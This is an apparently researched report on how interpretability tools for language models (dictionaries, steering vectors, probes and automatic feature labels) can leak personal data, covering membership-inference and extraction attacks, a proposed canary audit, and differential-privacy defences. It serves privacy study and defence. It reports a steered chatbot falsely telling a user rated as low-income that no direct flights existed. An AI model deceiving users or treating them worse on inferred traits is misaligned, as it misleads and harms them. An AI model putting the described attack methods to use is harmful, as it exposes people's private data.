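In extreme cases, training images can be extracted from a network trained to reconstruct them. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) studied image networks with far more parameters than they needed to reproduce their training images. When researchers repeatedly fed such a network's output back in as its next input, the result usually converged on a training image. This happens because the network returns each training image unchanged and moves nearby images closer to it.

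*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) describes networks that stored as many as 2,000 images this way. In one test, the researchers started from 40,000 images that weren't in the training data and 20,000 patterns of random noise, and every stable endpoint they found was a training image. An attacker could have recovered the images without knowing anything about them.

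The attack, which runs a dictionary on its own output, probably wouldn't work on an ordinary chat message, because a dictionary trained on hundreds of millions of vectors returns almost none of them unchanged. The vectors it rebuilds most accurately may be the ones that recur constantly, so saved profiles are again the place to look. The attack takes very little compute, so it is surprising that nobody seems to have tried it.

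Membership inference, or working out whether a person's data was in the training set, wouldn't require reading that data out of the dictionary. *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage* (2024) cites a 2022 membership inference attack by Zari and colleagues on principal component analysis, an older statistical method that also rebuilds data from a learned list of directions. A dictionary has many more features than principal component analysis has components, so there is no obvious reason to think dictionaries are immune.

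### When the memory belongs to the language model

Several studies examine memorization alongside dictionaries or activations. In each, the language model memorized the data, so these studies are not evidence that dictionaries memorize people.

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary to stop a model from leaking email addresses. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on Enron emails, then prompted it with lines such as "The email address of [NAME] is". They used 3,300 real pairs of names and addresses in four templates, for 13,200 prompts. The model completed 5.15% of them (about 680) correctly.

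The researchers then trained a dictionary with 65,536 features on about a billion tokens from The Pile. When they replaced the activations at layer 9 with the dictionary's reconstructions, the leakage rate was still 5.15%. The model leaked the addresses at the same rate without the dictionary, so the dictionary wasn't their source. Some of the addresses could also have been in the dictionary's training data, since The Pile includes a collection of Enron emails, but the result can be explained without that overlap.

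Next, they ranked the features by how strongly each one activated on 1,538 passages containing Enron email addresses, then switched off the highest-ranked ones while the model generated text.

| Features switched off | Prompts that leaked an address | Average accuracy on three question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% |
| 100 | 3.72% | 58.54% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.25% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.05% |

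This result is encouraging for privacy in the dictionary as well as in the model. Frikha and colleagues chose which features to switch off using data that excluded the email addresses they tested. If the dictionary had a separate feature for each person, switching off features chosen from other people's emails shouldn't have protected those addresses. The features that mattered must have been mostly general ones, such as features for email addresses or for text that looks like a message header. A dictionary trained on the Enron emails themselves could have features for individual people.

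**The Dark Subspace.** *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, asks whether a dictionary preserves the evidence that a document was in a language model's fine-tuning data. The researchers divided each activation into the part that the dictionary rebuilds and the part it misses, called the residual:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{r}$$

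Researchers trained membership detectors separately on the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and on the residual $\mathbf{r}$. In controlled tests on Pythia models, detectors did worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, but recovered much of the lost evidence from the residual. Detectors also did better on the residual than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and dictionary, across six model families. Differences in text length, vocabulary and activation size didn't explain the pattern, and neither did chance, which the researchers checked by shuffling the labels.

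A residual has a good deal of structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of the residual and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly.

If a project saves full activations, anyone who has them and the dictionary can calculate the residuals and look for signs that the language model trained on Ines's chats. Saving only feature strengths removes some of that evidence. The result fits the idea that dictionary features describe what many texts have in common and leave out what is peculiar to one. It doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on her message would rebuild it unusually well.

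The strongest results come from an attack that doesn't use a dictionary. In *Was My Data Used for Training?*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Tan, Luan and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on articles published after the models' original training had ended. To test a text, they split it into passages of 128 tokens, ran each through the model in a prompt asking it to continue or analyse the passage, and recorded the last token's activations in every layer. A second network, trained on texts already known to be in or out of the training data, learned to place the activations of training texts close together and those of other texts further away.

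The attack achieved an AUC of about 0.98. On the same kind of data, an attack based on the models' loss scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, so the activations contained far more evidence than the output. Simple tests based only on dates or vocabulary also did no better than chance, so the two groups of articles probably did not differ in an obvious way.

The attack was weaker on a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. On Pythia-12B and its original training set, The Pile, AUC was still 0.923, but the attack caught only 19% of the training texts at a false alarm rate of 1%. The attack also needs labelled examples. Fifty were enough when they came from the same source as the texts being tested, but when Tan and colleagues trained the detector on Wikipedia and scientific papers and tested it on news, AUC fell to between 0.71 and 0.89.

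Interpretability projects usually save activations from one layer, and the attack's accuracy depended heavily on which layer was used. For news articles and Llama 3 8B, AUC was 0.99 at layer 25 but 0.57 at layer 18. The attack also worked much better on the last token than on the first. A random sample of tokens from a middle layer might therefore reveal little about membership, but activations from a different layer could reveal a lot. The attack would detect what the language model had trained on, so retraining the dictionary wouldn't help.

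### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test dictionaries directly by planting invented people in the training data, using the canary method developed for language models. They would need an open chat model, a public set of chats and enough computing time to train a few dozen dictionaries. The language model would stay fixed, so the test should take far less computing than a comparable study of language models.

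1. **Write the records.** Invent 2,000 people, each with a name, a workplace, an illness and a four-digit reference, and write a message of about 40 tokens for each.
2. **Toss a coin for each person.** Put about half the people in the training data and keep the rest out. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed a way to audit privacy in a single training run in 2023, as *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes. Random assignment of many records makes this possible, because the people left out provide the comparison.
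3. **Vary the repetition.** Include each person's message 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with about 200 people at each level. This adds about 2.7 million tokens, less than 1% of a 400-million-token dataset. Place some messages at the start of conversations and others at the end, and reword some of the copies.
4. **Train several kinds of dictionary.** Compare one pass with eight, small datasets with large ones, and several sizes of dictionary. Repeat each setup with different random starting weights, since the rarest features change from run to run.

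To test membership, the researchers would measure how much better a dictionary rebuilds someone's message than dictionaries that never trained on it:

$$m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E_k - E$$

$E$ is the dictionary's average squared error on the message's activations, and $E_1$ to $E_K$ are the errors of $K$ reference dictionaries trained without that message. The references are necessary because some messages are easy for any dictionary to rebuild. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and Murakonda, 2021) uses reference models for the same purpose. With about 1,000 people left out of training, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about ten false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

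The four-digit references would allow a more sensitive test. The researchers could substitute each of the 10,000 possible codes into a person's message, run each version through the model and the dictionaries, and rank the codes by $m$. If the true code came first, its exposure would be 13.3, the same maximum as in the language-model experiments.

Extraction is the hardest test because the attacker would have only the dictionary's weights and the public language model. They could search for features that almost never fire on ordinary chats, convert each feature's direction into an approximate activation, and use an inversion tool to describe that activation. They could also run the dictionary repeatedly on its own output, as in the image experiments. The attack would succeed if it produced a planted name with the correct illness.

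The experiment also has to distinguish what the dictionary memorized from what the language model memorized. The clearest way is to fine-tune a second copy of the language model on the planted records and run the whole experiment with both the original and the fine-tuned copy.

| Did the language model train on the record? | Did the dictionary? | What a successful extraction would mean |
|---|---|---|
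| No | No | The attacker guessed, or the test is faulty |
| Yes | No | The language model memorized it |
| No | Yes | The dictionary memorized it |
| Yes | Yes | Either could be responsible |

The answer depends on the third row. If the attacks recovered none of the 200 people at a given level of repetition, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true recovery rate for records like these was below about 1.5%. This would be strong evidence that releasing similar dictionaries is safe against the attacks they tried, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has invented yet.

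Based on the theory so far, the most likely result is that a message that appears once in the training data leaves no detectable trace, while text repeated exactly at the start of hundreds of chats is detectable and sometimes gets its own features.

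## What can a probe or steering vector reveal about people?

Steering vectors and linear probes are much smaller than a dictionary, so they can store far less personal detail. But researchers often build them from a few hundred examples, so each person's message contributes a much larger share of the result. A probe built to recognize age or illness also creates a privacy risk for people whose data was not used to build it, because it works on their conversations too.

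### A steering vector is a published average

In 2008, Homer and colleagues found that they could tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. Ye and colleagues describe this as the first membership inference attack, and later researchers worked out how well the attack works against published averages in general. Thousands of averages can together reveal a good deal about a person even though each one reveals almost nothing, and publishing a steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B releases 4,096 of them.

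Suppose a kidney clinic wants its chatbot to sound gentler. It takes $n$ messages from patients, pairs each with a gentle reply and a brusque one, averages the differences in activations and puts the resulting vector $\mathbf{u}$ online. Ines's head teacher has found a copy of one of her exchanges, with both replies, and wants to know whether the clinic used it. The language model is public, so the head teacher can compute the difference vector for her pair, $\mathbf{q}$. They also compute $\mathbf{m}$, the average difference for similar texts that the clinic didn't use. The test is a single score:

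$$T = (\mathbf{q} - \mathbf{m}) \cdot (\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{m})$$

The first bracket is what is unusual about Ines's pair, and the second is what is unusual about the clinic's average. If the clinic used her pair, the second bracket includes $1/n$ of the first, so the two should point in slightly more similar directions than they would by chance.

To see how well this works, assume that the pairs are independent, that $\mathbf{m}$ is accurate, and that each of the $d$ numbers in a difference vector varies independently with the same variance $v$. If the clinic did not use Ines's pair, $T$ averages zero. It is a sum of $d$ products, each with variance $v \times v/n$, so its standard deviation is $v\sqrt{d/n}$. If the clinic did use her pair, $T$ averages $dv/n$. The signal divided by the noise is

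$$\frac{dv/n}{v\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, everything depends on the number of pairs:

| Pairs in the average | Signal over noise | Members detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 2% |

The head teacher would almost certainly get the right answer with 200 pairs, but would do barely better than guessing with 100,000. Including $k$ identical copies of a pair multiplies the signal by $k$, so twenty copies in a set of 100,000 would raise the ratio from 0.2 to about 4.

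### What weakens the test, and what restores it

Real activations don't vary independently. Many of the 4,096 numbers rise and fall together, and two numbers that always move together provide only one piece of evidence. The ratio then becomes $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/n}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_d)^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2}$$

and $v_1$ to $v_d$ are the variances along $d$ uncorrelated directions. If all the variances are equal, $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$. If 100 directions had nearly all the variation, it would be about 100. The ratio for the clinic's 200 pairs would fall from 4.5 to 0.7, and the test would detect about 5% of members at a 1% false alarm rate.

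An attacker who can estimate how the 4,096 numbers vary together can undo much of this. Dividing each uncorrelated direction by its standard deviation gives low-variance directions as much influence as high-variance ones. In the idealized case of normally distributed data, this brings the ratio back to $\sqrt{d/n}$. A good estimate takes many thousands of reference texts, but anyone can run public chats through a public model. Rounding in the released file might obscure the directions with the least variance. No published work seems to have measured either version of the test on a real steering vector, so the table shows what is possible in principle.

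The choice of reference texts matters as much as their number. If the head teacher computed $\mathbf{m}$ from chats by the general public, almost any message about dialysis would score highly, because the clinic's average is about dialysis. The test would then detect patients in general instead of people in the dataset. Identifying someone as a patient might be harmful enough, but the head teacher could already have learned that by reading the message. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues analysed a version of the test that tolerates noise in the published averages and needs only one reference sample.

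The head teacher may also lack one of the replies. If the activations for the two replies varied independently, having only one would divide the ratio by $\sqrt{2}$, from 4.5 to 3.2. But both replies follow the same message, so subtracting one activation from the other removes some of what they share, probably including part of what Ines wrote. A vector built from matched pairs may therefore contain less information about each message than one built by comparing two unrelated sets of texts.

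### A probe is a weighted sum of its examples

Nobody computes a probe's weights by averaging, but the result is surprisingly similar. Researchers usually train a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, a practice called L2 regularization. Training minimizes the prediction error plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$. At the minimum, the pull of the examples on the weights exactly balances the pull of the penalty towards zero, which gives

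$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the activation for example $i$, $y_i$ is its label (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $p_i$ is the trained probe's probability that the label is "yes". The probe's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training activations. If the penalty leaves out the offset $b$, as it usually does, the coefficients in that sum add up to zero. The probe's weights then point from a weighted average of the "no" activations to a weighted average of the "yes" activations, much as a steering vector does.

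Examples contribute very unequal amounts. One that the probe classifies confidently and correctly has $p_i$ close to $y_i$ and contributes almost nothing. Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives most harmless messages a probability of 0.1, but gives Ines's harmless message 0.9 because she wrote bluntly about needles and blood. Her activation has a coefficient of −0.9 in the sum, compared with −0.1 for the others, so a tracing test would have nine times as much signal to detect. A probe most exposes the people whose messages it misclassifies, and unusual writers are likely to be among them.

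Even without the penalty, a probe is still a weighted sum of its training activations if its weights start at zero and are adjusted by ordinary gradient descent, because every step adds multiples of those activations. Nobody seems to have published a tracing test on an interpretability probe.

### The attack on steering vectors

*PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as the first membership inference attack on a steered model. The attacker sees only the text the model writes, not the steering vector.

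The researchers used multiple-choice questions that test chatbots for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Each question has one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. They built the steering vector in the usual way, from the activations at the last token of each answer. The questions contain no real users' data, so the researchers had to plant a made-up personal secret, called a canary.

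Each canary record used invented words with the same first letter, so that the model couldn't know them from its earlier training. In the printed example, a question tagged with the word "Vessel" asks where "Velora" is. The answer that counts as showing the trait puts it in "Vastraa", and the other answer puts it in "Vellith". One trial went as follows:

1. Choose a tag and two possible target words.
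2. Toss a coin to decide which target goes into the canary record, and add that record to the hallucination dataset of about 1,000 questions.
3. Build the steering vector and apply it to the model.
4. Prompt the steered model 100 times with text containing the tag.
5. Count how many replies contain the first target. If the number is above 40 for Llama-2-7B, or above 70 for Qwen-2.5-7B, conclude that the first target was in the data.

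Over 1,000 trials, the attack on Llama wrongly reported the first target in 4% of the trials where it was absent and missed it in 1.8% of those where it was present. For Qwen, the rates were 2% and 0.5%. Goel and colleagues call this membership inference, but the coin toss makes it also resemble attribute inference, since the attacker knows that a record with this tag exists and works out which of two facts it contained. If the tag were Ines's name, the two facts could be "dialysis" and "diabetes".

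These error rates are remarkably low, given that the canary supplied only about a thousandth of the vector and that small share had to change what the model wrote. However, the thresholds differ greatly between the two models, and a real attacker would have to find them without knowing the answers. Still, the result shows that a small tool can leak information to someone who can only chat with the model, whereas the tracing test requires the vector itself.

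The opening diagram of *PrivSV*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, shows a more dramatic danger. An attacker mentions a patient called Bob, and a model steered with a hospital's vector replies with Bob's age and history of diabetes. This threat is hypothetical. The paper's experiments tested only whether an attacker could detect a canary, and a vector averaged over hundreds of patients can hold little information about any one of them.

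### Clipping and noise

Goel and colleagues also propose a defence, which has the same name as the paper, PSA. Before averaging the difference vectors, they clip them, which means shortening any that are longer than a chosen limit. They then divide all the vectors by that limit so that none is longer than 1. As a result, replacing one person's record can move the average by at most $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of vectors. Finally, they add random noise from a normal distribution to every number in the average and release only the noisy version.

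The combination satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is released. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in a single record, $A$ is the procedure that produces the vector, and $Q$ is any set of possible results. The definition requires

$$\Pr[A(D) \in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in Q] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 2$, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, with up to $\delta$ added to the product. An attacker who accepts wrongly flagging 1% of the people who are not in the data could therefore detect at most about 7.5% of those who are.

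The standard deviation of the noise determines $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

Goel and colleagues set the noise to 0.02 and $\delta$ to $1/(5n)$. For 1,000 records, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.42 per layer. They steer five layers, 11 to 15, for a total of about 2.1. They report these values as 0.4 and 2.0. They add the noise once, before anyone uses the vector, so the privacy guarantee holds no matter how many questions people later ask the model.

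The vector still changes the behaviour after this much noise is added, even though the noise is longer than the average it hides. Noise of 0.02 in each of 4,096 numbers has a total length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4{,}096} = 1.28$, while the average can't be longer than 1. But random noise spreads over all 4,096 directions, and only about 0.02 of it falls along the one direction that changes the behaviour. Every record contributes in roughly that direction, so the effect remains. The part unique to one record has a length of at most a thousandth, so the noise hides it.

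The accuracy figures for Llama-2-7B are consistent with this. They give the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer that shows the trait. The steered columns use a clipping limit of 10.

| Trait | Records | Total $\varepsilon$ | No steering | Clipped, no noise | Clipped, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 2.0 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 2.0 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
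| Refusal | 408 | 4.7 | 69.7 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 2.3 | 45.0 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Short-term reward | 950 | 2.1 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 5.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Willingness to be corrected | 290 | 6.6 | 79.7 | 91.4 | 91.5 |

The noise lowered scores by at most 1.7 points, but it removed more than half of the gain on sycophancy, where steering had only a small effect. On a general knowledge test, models steered with the private vectors scored at most 1.2 points below those steered with ordinary ones. With three times as much noise, one steered model answered a question about the capital of France with more questions about France. With four times as much, accuracy on sycophancy fell to 60.3%, below that of the unsteered model. Smaller models lost more accuracy than larger ones.

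The same table shows that the guarantee is weakest for people in the smallest datasets. With the noise fixed, $\varepsilon$ rises as the dataset shrinks, and at $\varepsilon = 6.6$ the guarantee allows one record to change a probability by a factor of about 735. Each person in a small dataset also contributes a larger share of the vector. Protecting them as well as the others would take several times as much noise.

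### Error rates that don't add up

To test the defence, Goel and colleagues repeated the canary attack on the private vectors and converted the error rates into an empirical $\varepsilon$, an estimate of how much leaks in practice. Their formula is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left(\ln\frac{1-\delta-f}{g},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-g}{f}\right)$$

where $f$ is the false alarm rate and $g$ is the share of canaries the attack missed. For Llama with the defence, the second term gives

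$$\ln\frac{1 - 0.0002 - 0.19}{0.10} = \ln 8.098 \approx 2.09$$

but the paper prints 0.6. Applying the formula to all four rows gives the following:

| Model and vector | False alarms | Missed | $\varepsilon$ as printed | $\varepsilon$ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 4% | 1.8% | 4.0 | 3.98 |
| Llama-2-7B, private | 10% | 19% | 0.6 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary | 2% | 0.5% | 6.0 | 5.28 |
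| Qwen-2.5-7B, private | 9% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.71 |

Rounding could explain the first row and perhaps the last, but not the middle two. The mismatch matters most for Llama's private vector. Goel and colleagues conclude that people are better protected in practice than the theory guarantees, because the empirical values are below the theoretical limit of 2.0, but Llama's value of 2.09 is about the same as that limit.

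A stricter check makes the figures harder to accept. With 1,000 records, swapping one target word for the other moves each layer's average by at most 0.002, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Over five layers, the shift is at most $\sqrt{5} \times 0.1 \approx 0.22$ standard deviations. Against normally distributed noise, even a perfect attack with a 10% false alarm rate would detect less than 15% of the canaries, but the printed rates for Llama imply that the attack detected 81%. Either the printed error rates are wrong or the trials differed from the stated settings, for instance by putting the canary in many records or adding less noise. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the experiment, but the experiment can't count as confirmation. Goel and colleagues have published their code, so another team could find out which explanation is right.

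Yang and colleagues ran a modified version of the attack on their own method, again with Qwen. Without noise, the attack had a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 25%. This was noticeably weaker than in the original study, although the vectors were also different. With their defence, the false alarm rate was 29% and the miss rate was 18%. They report an empirical $\varepsilon$ of 1.0 for the defence, but the formula above gives 1.4. For PSA, they repeat the original Qwen figures.

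Yang and colleagues also ran PSA at a total $\varepsilon$ of 2 and found a much larger loss of accuracy. On Mistral-7B, accuracy for refusal was 70% without steering, 84% with an ordinary vector and 48% with PSA. Part of the difference comes from the stricter privacy setting, since Goel and colleagues had allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 4.7 for that dataset. The setting doesn't explain the sycophancy result, where both teams used an $\varepsilon$ of about 2 and PSA still scored 7 points lower than no steering. PSA competes with Yang and colleagues' own method, which did far better in the same comparison.

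However, the $\varepsilon$ of 2 in their own method is a weaker guarantee. They use a variant of differential privacy in which protection weakens as the distance between two vectors grows. The probability of a given result can differ between the two by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon \times \text{distance}}$. At a distance of 10, that factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Similar vectors are therefore hard to tell apart, but a very unusual one may still be distinguishable.

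### People in new conversations

Adding noise protects the people whose examples were used to train a tool, and training on examples about invented people instead would protect them completely, but neither method protects people who later talk to the chatbot.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that estimate a user's age group, gender, education and economic status. Chen, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user played a given role, such as an adolescent or a low-income person. They fed these to Llama-2-13B-Chat, added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained regularized linear probes on the last token's activation. The best probes were right for 94% to 98% of the test conversations. A second set, intended for steering and trained on the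 end of the user's message, reached 91% to 96%.

These figures helped popularize the idea that a chatbot has a "user model", an internal picture of the person it is talking to. Two years later, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much of the accuracy came from the words alone. Garg trained simple classifiers, without a language model, on counts of words and short strings of letters in the same conversations.

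| Attribute | Probe on activations | Word counts | Word counts, different author model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 88% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | Not tested | 33% |
| Economic status | 97% | 96% | 90% | 33% |

Counting words predicted attributes such as age and gender about as well as reading activations did. In the column headed "different author model", Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy dropped, which shows that some of the cues came from GPT-3.5's writing style rather than from age or gender. The attributes were expected to show in the text, because Chen and colleagues had instructed the models to make them show. Garg adds that this doesn't prove that the model has no representation of its user, only that the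 published accuracies can't establish that it has one.

Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" every time would have scored about 86%, because all 19 had degrees, 11 were women, and nearly all were certainly aged 18 to 64. Averaged over all turns, the probes were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

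In a much larger test, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 English conversations from two research datasets, whose 2,720 participants had stated their own age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They put all of each participant's conversations in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing an individual.

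The probes generally did slightly better than both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. For Gemma on the larger dataset, most scores stayed below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every group counts equally, regardless of size. Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, did little better when asked to read the conversations in the other dataset and guess. Its guesses about gender and English proficiency beat always choosing the largest group, but its guesses about age, education, marital status, ethnicity and religion did not.

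These results probably understate what a company could infer from its own logs. The researchers who collected the data supplied the opening message for three-quarters of the conversations in the larger dataset, and each test used a single conversation. Zaman and Garimella's model did considerably better on country and gender when it had complete chat histories. The four attributes Chen and colleagues chose are also harder to infer from ordinary chats than something people mention outright. A probe for kidney disease would easily flag Ines's message, because it contains the word "dialysis".

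A probe adds little for someone reading a single message, but it is much more useful to a company that wants to classify all its users. The chatbot has already computed the activation, so a linear probe needs only about 4,000 multiplications to score it, and the company could run hundreds of probes on every message with little extra computation. Withholding a finished probe wouldn't prevent this, because anyone can generate the training data. Chen and colleagues needed between 2,400 and 4,500 invented conversations per attribute.

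### Transparency and profiling

Chen and colleagues built their probes to help users. Their prototype, TalkTuner, shows the four estimates beside the chat and lets people change them. The argument for such a display is that chatbots already treat people differently based on hidden guesses about them, which users should be able to see and correct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this an ethical need. The paper also traces one such guess to individual neurons, the single units inside a model's layers. In its example, a user describes enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model then has to fill in the user's gender on a form.

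Some evidence suggests that these guesses affect the chatbot's answers. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards a particular group, a GPT-4 judge could identify that group for at least 93% of the test questions for every attribute. In one case, after they set the user's economic status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said that none existed. When a participant made the same change, the chatbot shortened a trip to the Maldives from ten days to eight. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

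Most participants liked the display, and they rated their wish to see the estimates 6.1 out of 7 on average. One said of the hidden estimates, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". But five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy, some because a company could use the estimates for targeted advertising.

*DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how language models guess demographic details from users' questions, states the objection more fully. Once a system puts such a guess into words, other software can store it, combine it with other guesses and act on it, which creates profiles that users "cannot inspect, correct or opt out of". The guess may also be wrong. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model apparently took him for a woman. He can correct that error if the guess is displayed to him,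 but he may never see it in a stored profile.

The case for transparency is stronger if the chatbot is already acting on a guess about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits and medical, legal and political matters to their participants' conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did. In ordinary single chats, then, a demographic probe may often produce a guess that had little influence on the answer. Showing the user that guess would explain little, and computing it would create new personal data.

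A probe trained on real chats would probably rely on topics too. If Ines's sister asked for low-potassium recipes while cooking for Ines, a probe for kidney disease could easily mark the sister as a patient. She could correct the estimate if the company showed it to her. But if the company kept her correction, it would have a fact she supplied about her health instead of a guess.

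## What do example passages and automatic labels disclose?

An attacker can read personal facts directly in example passages, because they are people's own words, but has to do some work to extract such facts from a steering vector or a probe. A label written from the passages can also reveal details to people who never see the originals. If a project labels its dictionary using chats, the passages and labels are the most direct way for Ines Varga's message to reach a stranger.

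### From dataset to label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a labelling pipeline that other researchers have reused. It works as follows:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and the dictionary, and record where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from a public pretraining dataset.
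2. For each feature, choose passages on which it fires. They chose 40, each 32 tokens long.
3. Show the passages to a language model, with the activating tokens emphasized and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
4. Give the description to a model along with new passages and ask which ones activate the feature. The more often the model is right, the higher the label scores.

A project with a dashboard then publishes the label, usually beside the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, so a team can label a whole dictionary without anyone reading the results. The scores measure whether a label is accurate, not whether it reveals private information.

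The choice of passages in step 2 affects what a label reveals. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top-activating examples often produced concise labels that described those examples well but missed much of what activated the feature. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. An overly specific label is normally a quality problem, but it becomes a privacy problem if the top passages all come from one person.

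Scoring can also favour labels that reveal personal details. Suppose a feature's passages all come from one heavy user who writes about dialysis and a particular school. A label such as "requests for medical leave" would easily separate these passages from random text. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests labels on harder cases, where a similar feature fires and the one being labelled doesn't. If those cases were other people's requests for medical leave, a label that named the school would score better. Similarly, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judging model to be wary of vague descriptions such as "things" or "context words". These methods make labels more informative, so when a feature's passages come from one person, strangers can learn more about that person from the label.

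### Why the strongest passages expose rare messages

An average over thousands of conversations hardly changes when a project adds one more. A list of the strongest passages is different, because every entry is a piece of somebody's conversation. Suppose a feature fires in $m$ passages and its page shows the $k$ strongest. If Ines's passage is equally likely to have any rank, the probability that it appears is

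$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{k}{m}\right)$$

If a feature's page showed 20 passages chosen at random from those that activate it, a feature for schools that fires in 5,000 passages would have a 0.4% chance of showing any given one. A feature for dialysis that fires in only 12 would show them all. These counts are invented, but in general, the rarer the subject, the more likely the page is to show any given message about it, and rare subjects are often the ones that identify people. In practice, passages are ranked by how strongly they activate the feature, and someone describing their own treatment will probably activate a dialysis feature more strongly than someone who mentions it in passing.

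The text around the activating token can also disclose personal details. The examples in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* contain the activating token and up to 32 tokens before it. In Ines's message, "dialysis" comes a little over 20 tokens in, so such an excerpt would include her name and school.

Larger dictionaries have more of these rare features. When Paulo and colleagues ran their 10 million tokens through a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features never fired and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data. If a feature fires only a few dozen times, its page may show every passage it fired on.

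### Who receives the passages first

The labelling model often belongs to another company. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early version of the pipeline, used an OpenAI model. So did *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which applies the method of Paulo and colleagues to features for particular languages.

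| Project | Passages used to write each label | Labelling model | Passages used to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | 5 of the 20 strongest, 64 tokens each | GPT-4 | 10, read by GPT-3.5 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40, of 32 tokens each | Llama 3.1 70B | A mix of activating and non-activating passages |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | 40 of the strongest, with 32 tokens of context | GPT-4.1 | 100 for each of two tests |
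| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 30, including the 10 strongest | Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B | Up to 150 |

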